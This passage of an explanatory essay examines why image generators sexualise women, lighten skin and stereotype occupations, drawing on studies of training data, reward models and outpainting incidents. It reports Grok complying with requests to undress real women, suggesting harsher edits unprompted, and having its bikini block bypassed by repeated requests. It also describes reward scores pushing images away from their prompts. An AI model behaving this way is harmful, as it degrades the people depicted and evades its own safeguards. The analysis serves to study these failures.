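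So Japan stood out in both the data and the output. But from data to output, Japan's share fell by about 15 percentage points while the average rose by 13, which would not happen if the model simply copied the proportions in its data. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 100 nearest images are a small and extreme selection from everything the model learned about a phrase. CLIP also affects both sets, since Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to read its prompts. If CLIP links "Japanese" with nudity, both numbers would be higher. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered out sexual images before training, provides better evidence that the data matters. On the same test, its share of nude images was 12%, compared with 36% for version 1.4, though the two versions may differ in other ways.

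In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic labelling to record the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people in a smaller LAION collection. They then studied more than two thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they compared the share of women in training images whose captions used it with the share of women Stable Diffusion drew when given a prompt like "A picture of a sailor". A straight-line fit between the two shares explained 64% of the variation between words for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4.

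This means that counting captions is a good way to predict which words the model will associate with men and which with women. It doesn't show that the model keeps the data's proportions, because a straight line would still fit perfectly if every word came out twice as lopsided as in the data. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the third of the variation the line doesn't explain comes from indirect associations, in which a word picks up a gender from other words that often appear beside it. Curved lines improved the fit by only one to three points. Some of the unexplained variation may also arise because Stable Diffusion trained on a different LAION collection from the one they counted. Their results for race were inconclusive, because too few captions paired the words with people who weren't white.

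Other researchers have blamed the training data without examining it. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, gave ten Stable Diffusion models prompts for nude and violent scenes that didn't mention race. White people made up 41% of those in the sexual images and Black people 8%, but Black people made up about a quarter of those in scenes of gang violence. They thought the racial pattern in the sexual images very likely came from the training data. Girrbach and colleagues' count offers some support for the same explanation of the violent images, since the share of Black people was 51% higher than usual among images whose captions contained words about crime. But any explanation also has to account for Stable Diffusion 3, one of the ten models, which drew Black people in only 0.42% of its gang-violence images.

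### What is known about Adobe Firefly

For most commercial tools, nobody outside the company can do this kind of counting. Adobe has told the public more than many companies do about the sources of its training images for Firefly, the family of models behind Photoshop's generative features. It says it trains Firefly only on licensed content, such as its Adobe Stock library, and on public-domain content whose copyright has expired.

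Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the European Union's AI Act requires, gives a fuller list of sources for Firefly Image Model 5. The training set has more than a billion images, including commercially licensed images, OpenImages v7 (a public collection under permissive licences), private datasets from third parties, and a limited number of public-domain images from sites such as Flickr. It also includes synthetic images, some from an internal Adobe model and some from Firefly Image Model 5 itself. Creative Bloq had earlier reported that Firefly's training data included images from Midjourney, a competing generator. Synthetic images can carry one model's defaults into the next model's training set.

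The summary doesn't describe the people in the pictures. Stock photography might explain the open blouses, since commercial photographers often hire attractive models and pose them to sell something, and low necklines may be more common in their pictures than in office headshots. This is conjecture, because Adobe has published no count of necklines in Adobe Stock and nobody has identified the tool that altered Laraki's portrait. Even with a complete count, Firefly's behaviour might be hard to predict, because Adobe says it designs Firefly's outputs to be representative and to avoid harmful bias by gender, age and skin tone. If that works, Adobe's product decisions partly determine the default for those traits.

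### When the output is more lopsided than the data

*Bias amplification* means that a model's output is more lopsided than its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measure it for gender as a change in the distance from an even split:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Here T is the percentage of women among the training images for an occupation, and G is the percentage among the generated images. Suppose women make up 25% of the engineers in the training set and 10% of the engineers the model generates. The training set is 25 points away from an even split and the output is 40 points away, so the amplification is 15 points.

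Seshadri and colleagues first measured amplification by comparing generated images directly with training images. For each of 62 occupations, they had Stable Diffusion generate 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [OCCUPATION]". They then sampled 500 training images per occupation whose captions contained the occupation's name. On average, Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified the gender imbalance in the training images by 12.57 points.

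About 60% of the training captions stated the person's gender, and they did so more often when the gender was unexpected. In the mechanic images, 68% of captions for women mentioned gender, compared with 30% of captions for men. The prompts never mentioned gender, so they resembled the captions that omit it, which mostly accompany images of men. For engineers, women appeared in 40% of the training images whose captions gave a gender and in 10% of those whose captions did not. Women also appeared in 10% of the model's images of engineers, so the model did not amplify the imbalance in the training images whose captions resembled the prompt.

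Across all the occupations, leaving out captions that stated a gender reduced the average amplification to 8.66 points. Choosing instead the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt reduced it to 6.76. This helped because many captions containing "president" were about the presidents of companies or local business associations, whereas Stable Diffusion generated heads of state when given the word alone. Both corrections together reduced amplification to 4.35 points. When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, it was only 0.68.

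That last number slightly understates the problem because it includes captions that specify gender, such as "female mechanic". Those captions leave no gap for a default to fill, and the model got their gender right 98% of the time. For captions that gave no gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is the more relevant figure for defaults. That figure includes any effect of guidance in those runs. The correction also worked unevenly. With both adjustments, amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" but still 8.72 for "A portrait photo of", and Seshadri and colleagues could not explain the remaining amplification.

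Their result suggests that the network itself causes little of the amplification, but users who ask for "an engineer" still get a woman only one time in ten, when one in four engineers in the training set is a woman. People who caption photographs tend to leave out what they think is obvious, so the model learns that an unstated gender is probably the usual one. Users who leave gender out of a prompt often don't mean to imply one.

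This suggests that typing just "engineer" into an inpainting tool could produce a more stereotyped fill than typing nothing, at least where the visible pixels already make it clear that the person is an engineer. Models that use guidance have trained on some pictures without captions, so an empty prompt should correspond to the whole collection, while a short prompt should correspond to the pictures that people thought needed little description. Seshadri and colleagues generated only whole images, so their data can't be used to test this prediction.

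### Tuning images towards high scores

Most image models go through further training before release. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that most open models on LMArena's image leaderboard have been tuned in some way towards human preferences. Developers often do this with a *reward model*, a program that scores a picture and its prompt. Many reward models learn from people's choices between pictures, so a high score is supposed to mean that people would like the result.

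In *Bias at the End of the Score* (April 2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested what else changes in a picture when its score goes up. Their method, ReNO, leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise it starts from. The program generates a picture, scores it, adjusts the noise slightly to raise the score, and repeats. They ran this with three fast generators and several scores. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS were trained on human preferences, the Aesthetic score rates a picture's beauty without using the prompt, and CLIP measures how well the picture matches the prompt. As a control, they used a score they call Incompression, which rewards fine detail and uses no training data.

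The prompts used to measure sexualisation stated the person's race and gender but were otherwise mundane, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". One classifier judged whether each picture was sexual to any degree, and another program measured how much of the person's visible area was bare skin below the face. PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of pictures classified as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. In the example pictures, people lose clothing or take up sexualised poses as the score rises, though nothing in the prompt calls for it.

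To test for race, they used prompts that didn't specify it, such as "A photo of a doctor". They first searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from that prompt, and then used each score to change the noise. The table gives, for each starting group, the percentage of pictures that a classifier labelled as white after the change.

| Score that ReNO maximised | Asian at the start | Black at the start | Latino at the start |
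|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| ImageReward | 83.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 |
| CLIP | 40.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| PickScore | 30.6 | 8.0 | 24.4 |
| Aesthetic | 15.6 | 5.7 | 38.5 |
| Incompression (control) | 15.0 | 10.4 | 33.3 |

The control row is needed because changing the noise for any reason changes some faces, and the classifier makes mistakes. Averaged over the three groups, Incompression, the control, turned the people in about 20% of the pictures white. PickScore, which sexualised women most, did so in 21%, so it had little overall effect on race. HPS did so in 89% but added less sexual content than PickScore. ImageReward turned women into men more than 39% of the time. If the generators' own training data were pulling the pictures towards one default, the scores should have moved them in similar directions.

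Abdel Magid and colleagues then scored existing sets of pictures in which mainly the person's race or gender varied. The reward models HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest even when the prompt was "dishonest", so the preference was not limited to flattering prompts. With prompts naming occupations, scores tended to be higher for women in jobs that many American women hold and for men in male-dominated jobs. A reward model therefore adds a second set of learned associations between prompts and the race or gender of the people pictured.

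This experiment pushes one picture at a time towards a high score, which may be harsher than ordinary tuning. Mannering and colleagues tuned the models themselves, training Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score well on HPSv2.1 and a separate generator of celebrity faces to score well on PickScore. Over three rounds of training, the faces from both models became noticeably younger and more female, and their predicted attractiveness trended upwards. Optimizing for ImageReward in the picture-by-picture experiment had often turned women into men, so the direction of a gender shift depends on the reward model and the set-up.

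Mannering and colleagues also traced the preference for attractive faces to the people doing the rating. Forty-seven participants ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. With a generic caption, all five preference-based reward models the researchers tested also tended to score a face higher after it was edited to look more attractive. For four of the five, attractiveness tracked the score more closely than any of the other 39 facial attributes they edited.

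Optimizing for a reward model's score can even make images contradict the prompt. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α produced faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of adjusting the noise to raise the score from the reward model HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. HPSv2.1 is meant to give higher scores to images that match the prompt, yet its score rose as the images moved away from it.

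None of these tests involved filling in a missing part of an existing photograph. In that task, a visible face would presumably keep a tool from changing someone's race as freely as HPS did here. The face would put less of a limit on what clothes the tool generates below the edge of a crop, and PickScore's effect would be most worrying there.

### Typicality bias in text

Language models usually go through preference tuning too, and raters seem to favour the familiar there as well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias*, meaning that people prefer more conventional text even when the alternative is just as good. They write the score that raters give a response as

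r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where x is the prompt and y is the response. The first term, r_true, is the response's real quality. In the second, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the model gave the response before tuning, which stands in for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. The last term is noise.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the likelier response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Using probabilities from two different untuned models, they estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero. I expect some of this is ordinary good judgement, since likelier text may also be clearer, and the clearer of two equally correct answers is more helpful.

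Preference tuning then looks for the model that earns the highest scores, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the untuned model. The best solution has the form

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several responses are equally good, the last factor cancels out, and tuning raises the old probabilities to the power γ. Suppose an untuned model begins an email with "I hope this message finds you well" 60% of the time and with an equally good alternative 40% of the time. With α = 0.57 and an illustrative β of 0.1, γ is 6.7. Tuning then makes the stock phrase about 15 times as likely as the alternative, up from 1.5 times, so it appears 94% of the time. Unlike idealised guidance, which sharpens only the fit with the prompt, typicality bias also sharpens the model's existing preferences.

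The formula predicts that tuning hides the wider range of responses without erasing it, and one of the paper's tests fits that prediction. Tuned models kept answering California or Texas when asked directly to name a US state. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a set of answers with probabilities, the probabilities averaged over ten trials came close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of training text.

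Other work also links the loss of variety to preference tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and later preference tuning reduced it. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on examples can leave a model either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset.

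Some defaults are hard to explain as exaggerations of patterns in the training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using bare requests such as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. The name Elias occurred 2,428 times per million words, about 900 times as often as in a collection of contemporary novels.

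One of the four models belongs to the OLMo 3 family, whose training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. "Elias" occurred only 4 times per million words in the fiction from the model's main training data and 52.7 times per million in the stories used for later training, still far below the models' own rate. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used for later training contained at least one of the 11 words most characteristic of the generated stories, which include "Elias" and "lighthouse". The share was 3.0% among the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

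Raising probabilities to a power favours whatever was already most likely, and nothing in these counts suggests that Elias was. But as with the engineer captions, what matters is how often the untuned model produces the name after the prompt, here "Write a story". That could differ greatly from the name's frequency in all fiction, and the counts don't measure it. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that tuning steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, which would leave the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice, but they left that for future work.

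### Telling the causes apart

The evidence supports different explanations for different parts of a default. The training data explains much of why Stable Diffusion depicts some occupations as male and others as female, and probably why prompts naming some nationalities produce nudity. Sampling can exaggerate such a pattern, as PULSE's search did with cats and dogs, and it can also favor one option when the model assigns them equal probability. The changes in race and clothing under HPS and PickScore came from the scores, because the generator and the prompt stayed the same. But reward models also have training data. PickScore was trained on the choices of anonymous users of a web app, so its higher scores for bare skin may reflect those users' preferences.

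Nobody can yet divide a commercial tool's default into percentages for each cause, and the causes may not add up neatly, since tuning works on whatever the earlier training produced. To separate them, an outsider would need:

- the training images and captions in searchable form, to count the ones that resemble a particular crop and prompt;
- copies of the model from before and after preference tuning, to run on the same inputs with the same starting noise;
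- control over guidance and other sampling settings, and a record of any text the product adds to the user's prompt;
- the reward model, or the human ratings behind it.

With the two copies and the sampling controls, a tester could measure the effects of tuning and sampling without seeing any training images. Attributing the rest to particular data requires the first item, the training data itself, and even a close match between data and output is only a correlation. The strongest test is to change the data and retrain the model, which costs far more than most outsiders can afford.

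Open language models come closest to offering this access. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds passages in an OLMo model's output that appear word for word in the model's training data. In one example, it matched "I'm going on an adventure", from a Tolkien-style story, to hobbit fan fiction. The model could have learned the phrase there, though the same words may occur in many other documents. Firefly's users have no equivalent tool. They can run the same crop through Photoshop a hundred times and count the open blouses, but they couldn't use Adobe's published summary to trace the result to stock photographs, synthetic images or later tuning.

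## Sexualised completions of women's pictures

Counting the clothes that a model adds to cropped portraits doesn't require access to its training data, but few people have done it. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2021) reports what seems to be the first direct test. It used iGPT, an OpenAI model that works like an early language model but predicts pixels instead of words. Given the top of a picture, iGPT generates the rest one pixel at a time. The test portraits showed ten artificial people, five who looked male and five who looked female, generated by StyleGAN, the face generator that PULSE also used. Steed and Caliskan cropped each portrait below the neck and had iGPT complete it eight times.

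That gave 40 completions for each gender. Of the women's, 21 (52.5%) showed a bikini or a low-cut top. Of the men's, 3 (7.5%) were shirtless or showed a low-cut top, and 17 (42.5%) showed a suit or other clothes that suggest a career.

iGPT takes no prompt, so guidance can't explain the gap. Steed and Caliskan also left the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities, at 1.0, which does neither. They suspected the sexualised way in which pictures on the internet portray people, especially women. The model had learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million web photographs meant for recognising objects. People often appear in such a collection because they are wearing, holding or standing near one of the objects, so it may contain many clothes that someone photographed for their own sake.

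Steed and Caliskan call the experiment a qualitative case study, and with only ten faces it can't support much more than qualitative conclusions. The public version of iGPT works on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so a low neckline differs from a high one by only a few pixels. The 52.5% figure combines bikinis, which are out of place under almost any portrait, with low-cut tops, which many women wear to work. Steed and Caliskan also give no figure for women in suits to compare with the men's 42.5%.

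### The Ocasio-Cortez picture

Many people know this experiment through a picture of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The AI Incident Database's *An AI saw a cropped photo of AOC* (2021) reproduces an MIT Technology Review story whose headline says that an AI completed a cropped photo of her with a bikini. But the published paper doesn't mention her. It says that Steed and Caliskan used artificial faces to avoid harming real people, and the only completions it prints are eight pictures of an artificial man, six of which show him in career clothes.

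The paper's text seems to have changed. Leow (2021), in *AI Places AOC In A Bikini After Being Shown A Cropped Photo*, quotes a warning in it about "fake, sexualized depictions of women (in this case, a politician)" and says that the paper includes pixelated copies of some of the pictures. In the published version, the matching sentence warns only of "biased depictions of people". So the bikini picture probably did come from the researchers, who then removed it from the paper. The percentages in Leow's article match the published ones apart from rounding, but the published ones are for artificial faces. The Ocasio-Cortez picture shows that iGPT could produce such a completion of a real woman, but not how often it would.

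### Georgie Purcell on Nine News

In late January 2024, the Australian broadcaster Nine showed an altered picture of Georgie Purcell, a Victorian state MP. Thomson (2024) reports in *Nine was slammed for 'AI editing' a Victorian MP's dress* that the picture had her in a tank top that exposed her midriff, but she had worn a dress. Nine had resized the photo to fit a television graphic, which left a new area to fill. Purcell accused the channel of sexism and said she couldn't imagine the same happening to a male MP.

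Nine apologised. Hugh Nailon of 9News Melbourne said that "automation by Photoshop created an image that was not consistent with the ...". Adobe replied that "any changes to this image would have required human intervention and approval". Several news outlets presented this as casting doubt on Nine's account, but Cam Wilson pointed out in the Australian news site Crikey that the two statements are compatible. Somebody at Nine had to open the photo, run the tool and accept the result, but the tool could still have generated the midriff.

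Thomson doubted that the process was fully automated, but thought the tool could plausibly have produced the bare midriff if Nine had started from a tight crop.

Nine's explanation may still be incomplete. Crikey says that the broadcast picture changed Purcell's body as well as her clothes. A reader objected that Photoshop's generative fill only draws in the blank part of the canvas and the strip that joins it to the photo, so it can't enlarge a bust that the crop already shows. If the crop ended above the chest, the tool would have had to generate the bust too, and the objection wouldn't apply. If it ended lower, someone must have changed the bust another way. Nine's working file would show where the crop ended, but it isn't public.

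### Crikey's test of Photoshop

Wilson tried to recreate the graphic. He installed a fresh copy of Photoshop on a new Adobe account and collected photos of three women (Purcell, Jacinta Allan and Pauline Hanson) and three men (Anthony Albanese, Peter Dutton and Adam Bandt), all politicians. He chose photos taken from similar angles and cropped just below the chest, with a mix of formal and casual clothes. He then used generative fill to extend each photo downwards, left the prompt blank, and looked only at the first three fills Photoshop offered.

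| Photo | What Photoshop added |
|---|---|
| Purcell, apparently the crop that Nine used | Bikini briefs or very short shorts |
| Hanson in Parliament | A short dress and bare legs |
| Hanson's Facebook profile picture | A bare midriff and sports tights |
| Allan's professional headshot | Briefs |
| Allan in a blouse, from a newspaper photographer | Trousers |
| The three men in suits | Suits |
| The men in T-shirts | Jeans or other full-length trousers |

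Every woman received at least one revealing fill and no man did. If three of the six politicians were bound to get such a fill and gender played no part, the chance that those three would be the three women is 1 in 20. That is suggestive, but the calculation assumes that the photos were otherwise comparable, which Wilson himself doubted. He called the experiment "far from scientific" because it involved few people and few attempts, and the photos varied a good deal despite his efforts to match them.

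The fills also differ in how revealing they are. A sexualised completion adds exposed skin, underwear or sexual emphasis that neither the context nor the user called for. Briefs under a politician's headshot are plainly an example. A short dress is a milder case, and some viewers might see nothing sexual in sports tights. The article doesn't report how many fills in each set of three were revealing, so readers can't calculate how often Photoshop produced them.

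The model added briefs to one of Allan's two photos of the same woman and trousers to the other. The blouse photo may have contained more clues about the rest of the outfit, or the two results may have been different draws from similar probabilities. Repeating each fill 50 times would have distinguished these explanations.

### What else could explain the difference

Some cropped pictures contain real evidence of revealing clothes. A beach in the background makes swimwear more likely, and bare shoulders do too, though less strongly. A model that responds to such cues is using the context correctly, even if its guess is wrong. Such cues may partly explain what happened to Purcell. The tool, or whoever used it, turned her dress into a tank top, which suggests that the photo showed bare arms. They explain the cases of Hanson in Parliament and Allan's headshot much less well, because a parliamentary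 chamber and a professional portrait both suggest ordinary working clothes.

Formal clothes for men and women also differ, as Wilson noted. A suit jacket nearly always comes with matching trousers, so a man's jacket largely determines what he is wearing below the crop. A woman's jacket or blouse could go with trousers, a skirt or a dress, some of which show the legs. A perfectly accurate model would therefore draw more bare legs for women in formal clothes than for men. It would not draw the women in briefs, though, because women don't wear briefs as the bottom half of a formal outfit. The men in T-shirts are also a useful check, since a T-shirt goes with shorts or swimming trunks as easily as with jeans, and Photoshop still gave these men full-length trousers every time.

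Cropping two people at the same height can leave the model with different amounts of information. A crop just below the neck may keep a man's collar and the knot of his tie, while the neckline of a woman's top usually falls in the part the model has to fill in. This could have widened the gap between women and men in the iGPT experiment, because the model would have had to rely more on its prior when completing women's pictures. It doesn't explain why the model's prior favoured bikinis.

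Alternatively, the person using the tool may have chosen the revealing version. Adobe's help page *Expand images with generative AI* (2025) describes how users can leave the prompt empty to have the tool fill the space based on the surrounding pixels, then select one of the images it offers. The operator at Nine could have rejected two modest fills, or could have had only three bad ones to choose from. The operator's choice would explain which image appeared on screen, but not why the tool offered one with a bare midriff.

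Generating fills in sets of three affects how to read tests like Crikey's. If each fill has a 10% chance of being revealing, a set of three will contain at least one revealing fill 27% of the time. If the chance is 30%, it will do so 66% of the time. A tester who records only the worst fill in each set will report a much higher rate than one who counts every fill. The same arithmetic applies to the men's pictures, though, and Wilson found no revealing fills among those.

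None of these explanations accounts for the whole pattern. Cues in the photos and differences in clothing probably explain some of the bare arms and legs, and the operator's role explains why Nine broadcast the picture. The briefs are harder to explain unless the default differs by gender, but they appeared under only two photos.

### Whether current tools still do this

Adobe has updated Photoshop many times since Wilson's test, but a blank prompt and a harmless picture could still produce nudity a year and a half after the Purcell case. The Adobe user forum post *generative expansion of photos leads to inappropiate results* (August 2025) describes expanding an ordinary photo of friends standing in a garden, cut off above the legs. The user left the prompt blank in Photoshop 26.10, and one of the three fills showed the user without trousers and holding something that resembled deformed genitals.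 This is one bad result from one photo, and the user apparently had no complaint about the other two fills.

*New Generative Expand too restrictive* (JoseLFashionPhoto, 2026), a March 2026 post by a professional portrait and fashion photographer, complains instead that after the latest update Generative Expand failed on pictures of models in bikinis or lingerie. It gave no warning and produced no image, while Firefly outside Photoshop still worked on the same material. If Adobe now blocks results that show a lot of skin, fills like those Crikey saw in 2024 might no longer reach the user. But if it only rejects photos that already show a lot of skin, Allan's headshot would still pass the check.

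A controlled test could tell these apart, but as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published one for outpainting with 2025 and 2026 models. The direct evidence on sexualised completions comes from a 2020 model's completions of ten artificial faces, early 2024 Photoshop's completions of pictures of six politicians, and individual cases like Purcell's and Laraki's. Larger studies cover other tasks.

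### Evidence from other tasks

One of these tasks is matching pictures to descriptions. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested nine CLIP-type models. They collected 20 pictures of women and 20 of men for each of three fields (science, medicine and business), excluding any that were sexually suggestive. They scored each picture by subtracting its average similarity to phrases such as "physician" or "business leader" from its average similarity to phrases such as "person to kiss". They then divided the difference between the women's and men's average scores by the standard deviation of all the scores. By convention, a result of 0.8 or more is a large effect.

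For business, the women's pictures were closer to the sexual phrases by a statistically significant margin in eight of the nine models. The same was true in seven models for medicine and three for science. In the version of CLIP whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses, the score varied from 1.11 for doctors to 0.68 for executives and −0.07 for scientists.

The researchers had excluded suggestive pictures, so revealing clothes are unlikely to explain the result. The models had learned to associate professional women with sex more than they did professional men. An image generator that reads its prompts through CLIP could pick up this association from it. The association is much less able to influence a fill this way when the prompt is blank, so the study is more relevant to what happens when a user types "a doctor" than to Crikey's test.

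Wolfe and colleagues also tested generation from text alone, using prompts that gave only an age from 12 to 18 and the word "girl" or "boy". Depending on the age, an automatic detector flagged as sexualised up to 73% of the girls' pictures from VQGAN-CLIP, an older generator, and up to 42% of those from Stable Diffusion. For boys the share never exceeded 9%. The detector doesn't seem to have inflated these numbers, since two researchers who checked 200 of the VQGAN-CLIP pictures for 18-year-olds each judged more of them sexualised than the detector had flagged.

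The size of the effect also depends on the nationality of the women in the prompt. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with prompts such as "a front-facing photo of a woman from India", generating 50 pictures for each. A detector scored every picture from 0 to 1 on a category called "sexy". Pictures of women averaged 0.77 for Venezuela, 0.62 for Mexico, 0.39 for India and 0.32 for the United States. The paper gives two averages for the United Kingdom, 0.16 in the results table and 0.11 in the text. Prompts for men averaged 0.04. These figures are average scores, not the percentage of pictures that were sexualised.

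The paper's title refers to women of colour, but the table only partly fits that description. Women from Ethiopia (0.14) and Japan (0.13) scored slightly below British women, while women from Latin America, including Mexico, scored by far the highest. Japan's low score contrasts with the earlier finding by Schramowski and colleagues that "japanese body" produced more nudity in version 1.4 than prompts naming any other nationality. The two studies used different prompts and different versions, and the developers had removed sexual images from the later version's training data. A default found with one prompt and one version may therefore not hold for others.

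The scores need some caution. The detector gives each picture a probability for each of five categories, and these should add up to 1, yet the published averages for Colombian women are 0.73 for "sexy" and 0.51 for "neutral", which already add up to 1.24. Ghosh and Caliskan also looked at the pictures directly and saw the same broad pattern. Most pictures of American and European women were headshots, while those of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women showed and accentuated the breasts and hips.

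This difference in framing matters for outpainting. A model can score low on such a test because it stops drawing at the shoulders. When a user asks a tool to extend a headshot downwards, it has to draw the rest of the body, and the low score is a poor guide to what it would draw there.

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated 5,984 pictures from prompts that asked for whole bodies. The prompts began "A full length realistic photo of" and continued with a man, a woman or a non-binary person and a feature such as blue eyes or a wide nose. Two image models each received every prompt twice, once as written and once after a language model had expanded it into a longer description. Sixty women and non-binary social media users in the UK rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three people rating each one.

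Dinkar and colleagues' headline result is that 22% of the pictures contained explicit content despite safe-for-work training. The 22% covers the upper half of a six-point scale from safe for work to not safe for work. Raters judged nudity and sexualisation in the same question, so a picture of someone in tight clothes could be counted. The figure also pools two models, F-Lite and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and only F-Lite had trained exclusively on images marked as safe for work. The researchers found no significant difference between the models' ratings, so F-Lite probably produced a fair share of the 22%.

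The study also gives some reason to doubt that models sexualise women by default. Dinkar and colleagues report that pictures of women from neutral prompts were rated significantly lower for sexual content than pictures of men from flattering prompts, and that prompts with unflattering features raised the ratings for every gender. The direction of these comparisons needs checking against the raw ratings, though, because the statistics program named in the paper reports each difference as the second group minus the first. If the published table follows that convention, its signs would mean the opposite, with neutral prompts for women receiving the higher ratings.

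*Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared what men and women are doing in generated pictures. Four image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, drew a man and a woman in the same job from the same starting noise, using prompts that differed only in the gender word. The men tended to be working, while the women tended to pose for the camera. This difference appeared only when the prompt named a job, and it was larger for jobs that few women hold.

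The main score in this study covers activity, gaze, framing, posture and held objects. It doesn't measure bare skin, and a woman in overalls smiling beside a machine isn't sexualised. The study does provide a much cleaner comparison than Crikey could make, because only one word can have caused the difference within each pair. When a tool completes a photo, the visible part already fixes the head and shoulders, so the tool has less freedom over posture than these generators had, but just as much over clothes that lie wholly below the crop.

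Image generators can produce sexualised results even when given photos of a particular person. A reporter for MIT Technology Review (2022) tried Lensa, an app that makes portraits of its users, hoping to be shown as an astronaut or warrior, as colleagues had been. The 100 avatars included "tons of nudes", although the reporter had not asked for nudity. Lensa was making new pictures rather than filling gaps in existing ones.

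### Unrequested and requested sexualisation

In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X made sexualised pictures of real women by asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress them. These users typed what they wanted, and Grok's fault was complying. On 19 January 2026, a researcher for Hatewatch, a publication of the American civil-rights organisation SPLC, uploaded photos of a woman and tried some of the prompts that had spread on X. Grok hid the results of requests to put her in a bikini, though they were partly visible while loading. Repeatedly asking for a more revealing shirt got around the restriction.

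When a user asks for a woman to be shown in a bikini and the model complies, the result gives no evidence about what the model adds by default. Whether a model obeys such requests doesn't determine how it fills a gap when the prompt is blank. A model that refused every one of them could still extend a headshot into a body in briefs. Counts of sexualised pictures online include both requested and unrequested content, so they can't show how often the tools add it by themselves.

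The remedies also differ. A filter on prompts can block many requests to undress someone, but it can't help when the prompt is blank. A filter on finished pictures could catch both requested and unrequested sexualisation, but it would also block legitimate swimwear photography. Changing the model's default would help the employee who only wanted a taller headshot, but would do little to stop someone determined to get a bikini.

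Some cases fall between the two. Suppose a user asks only for a beach background and the tool also replaces a woman's blazer with a swimsuit. The user never mentioned her clothes, but the word "beach" was a strong cue for swimwear, much as a real beach in the photo would have been. Grok also suggested further changes without being asked. After it added bruises to a woman's body at the Hatewatch researcher's request, it suggested "tattered clothing edges".

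It usually isn't possible to tell from the finished picture whether the user asked for the sexualised content or the software added it unprompted. Someone who typed "bare midriff" and someone who left the prompt box empty could end up with the same image, and the first could then blame the software. Thomson mentions content credentials, a record of the equipment and edits behind an image. Adobe has promoted them since 2019, but few organisations had adopted them by early 2024. A record that a generative tool had extended Purcell's photo would have supported part of Nine's account. Ruling out a request for more skin would also have required the text of the prompt, or proof that there was none.

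## Race, gender, age and visible difference in filled and edited pictures

Anyone can see what the tool changed in an edited photograph by comparing it with the original, which shows what the person looked like. Most extended photographs have no such original.

On 14 July 2023 Rona Wang, a 24-year-old Asian American graduate student at MIT, posted a photo of herself and an AI-edited version on X. According to Inquirer Technology's *AI photo editor turns Asian MIT student white* (2023), she uploaded a picture of herself in a red MIT sweatshirt to Playground AI and typed "Give the girl from the original photo a professional LinkedIn profile photo". The woman in the result had lighter skin, blue eyes, thinner lips and dimples, and looked white. Wang was amused at first, but she also told The Boston Globe that she worried about more serious uses, such as a company letting AI pick the most "professional"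 job candidates and getting the ones who look white.

Playground's founder, Suhail Doshi, replied that the models "aren't instructable like that" and that the tool would "pick any generic thing based on the prompt". Picking something generic is close to what "default" means, but Wang's photo already showed her eyes, lips and skin, so there was no gap to fill there.

The editing method may have created a gap. Many tools of that period edited a picture by adding noise and then removing it with the prompt as a guide. A little noise leaves the face intact, but a lot leaves only the pose and rough colours, so the model has to generate new features, much as PULSE did for a pixelated Obama. The published account doesn't give Wang's settings, so this explanation is likely but not established.

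Newer editors can use the original photo throughout the process, but they still sometimes change faces. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) describes getting back a changed version of her own face, which the tool seemed to have "improved".

### Scars, skin conditions and headscarves

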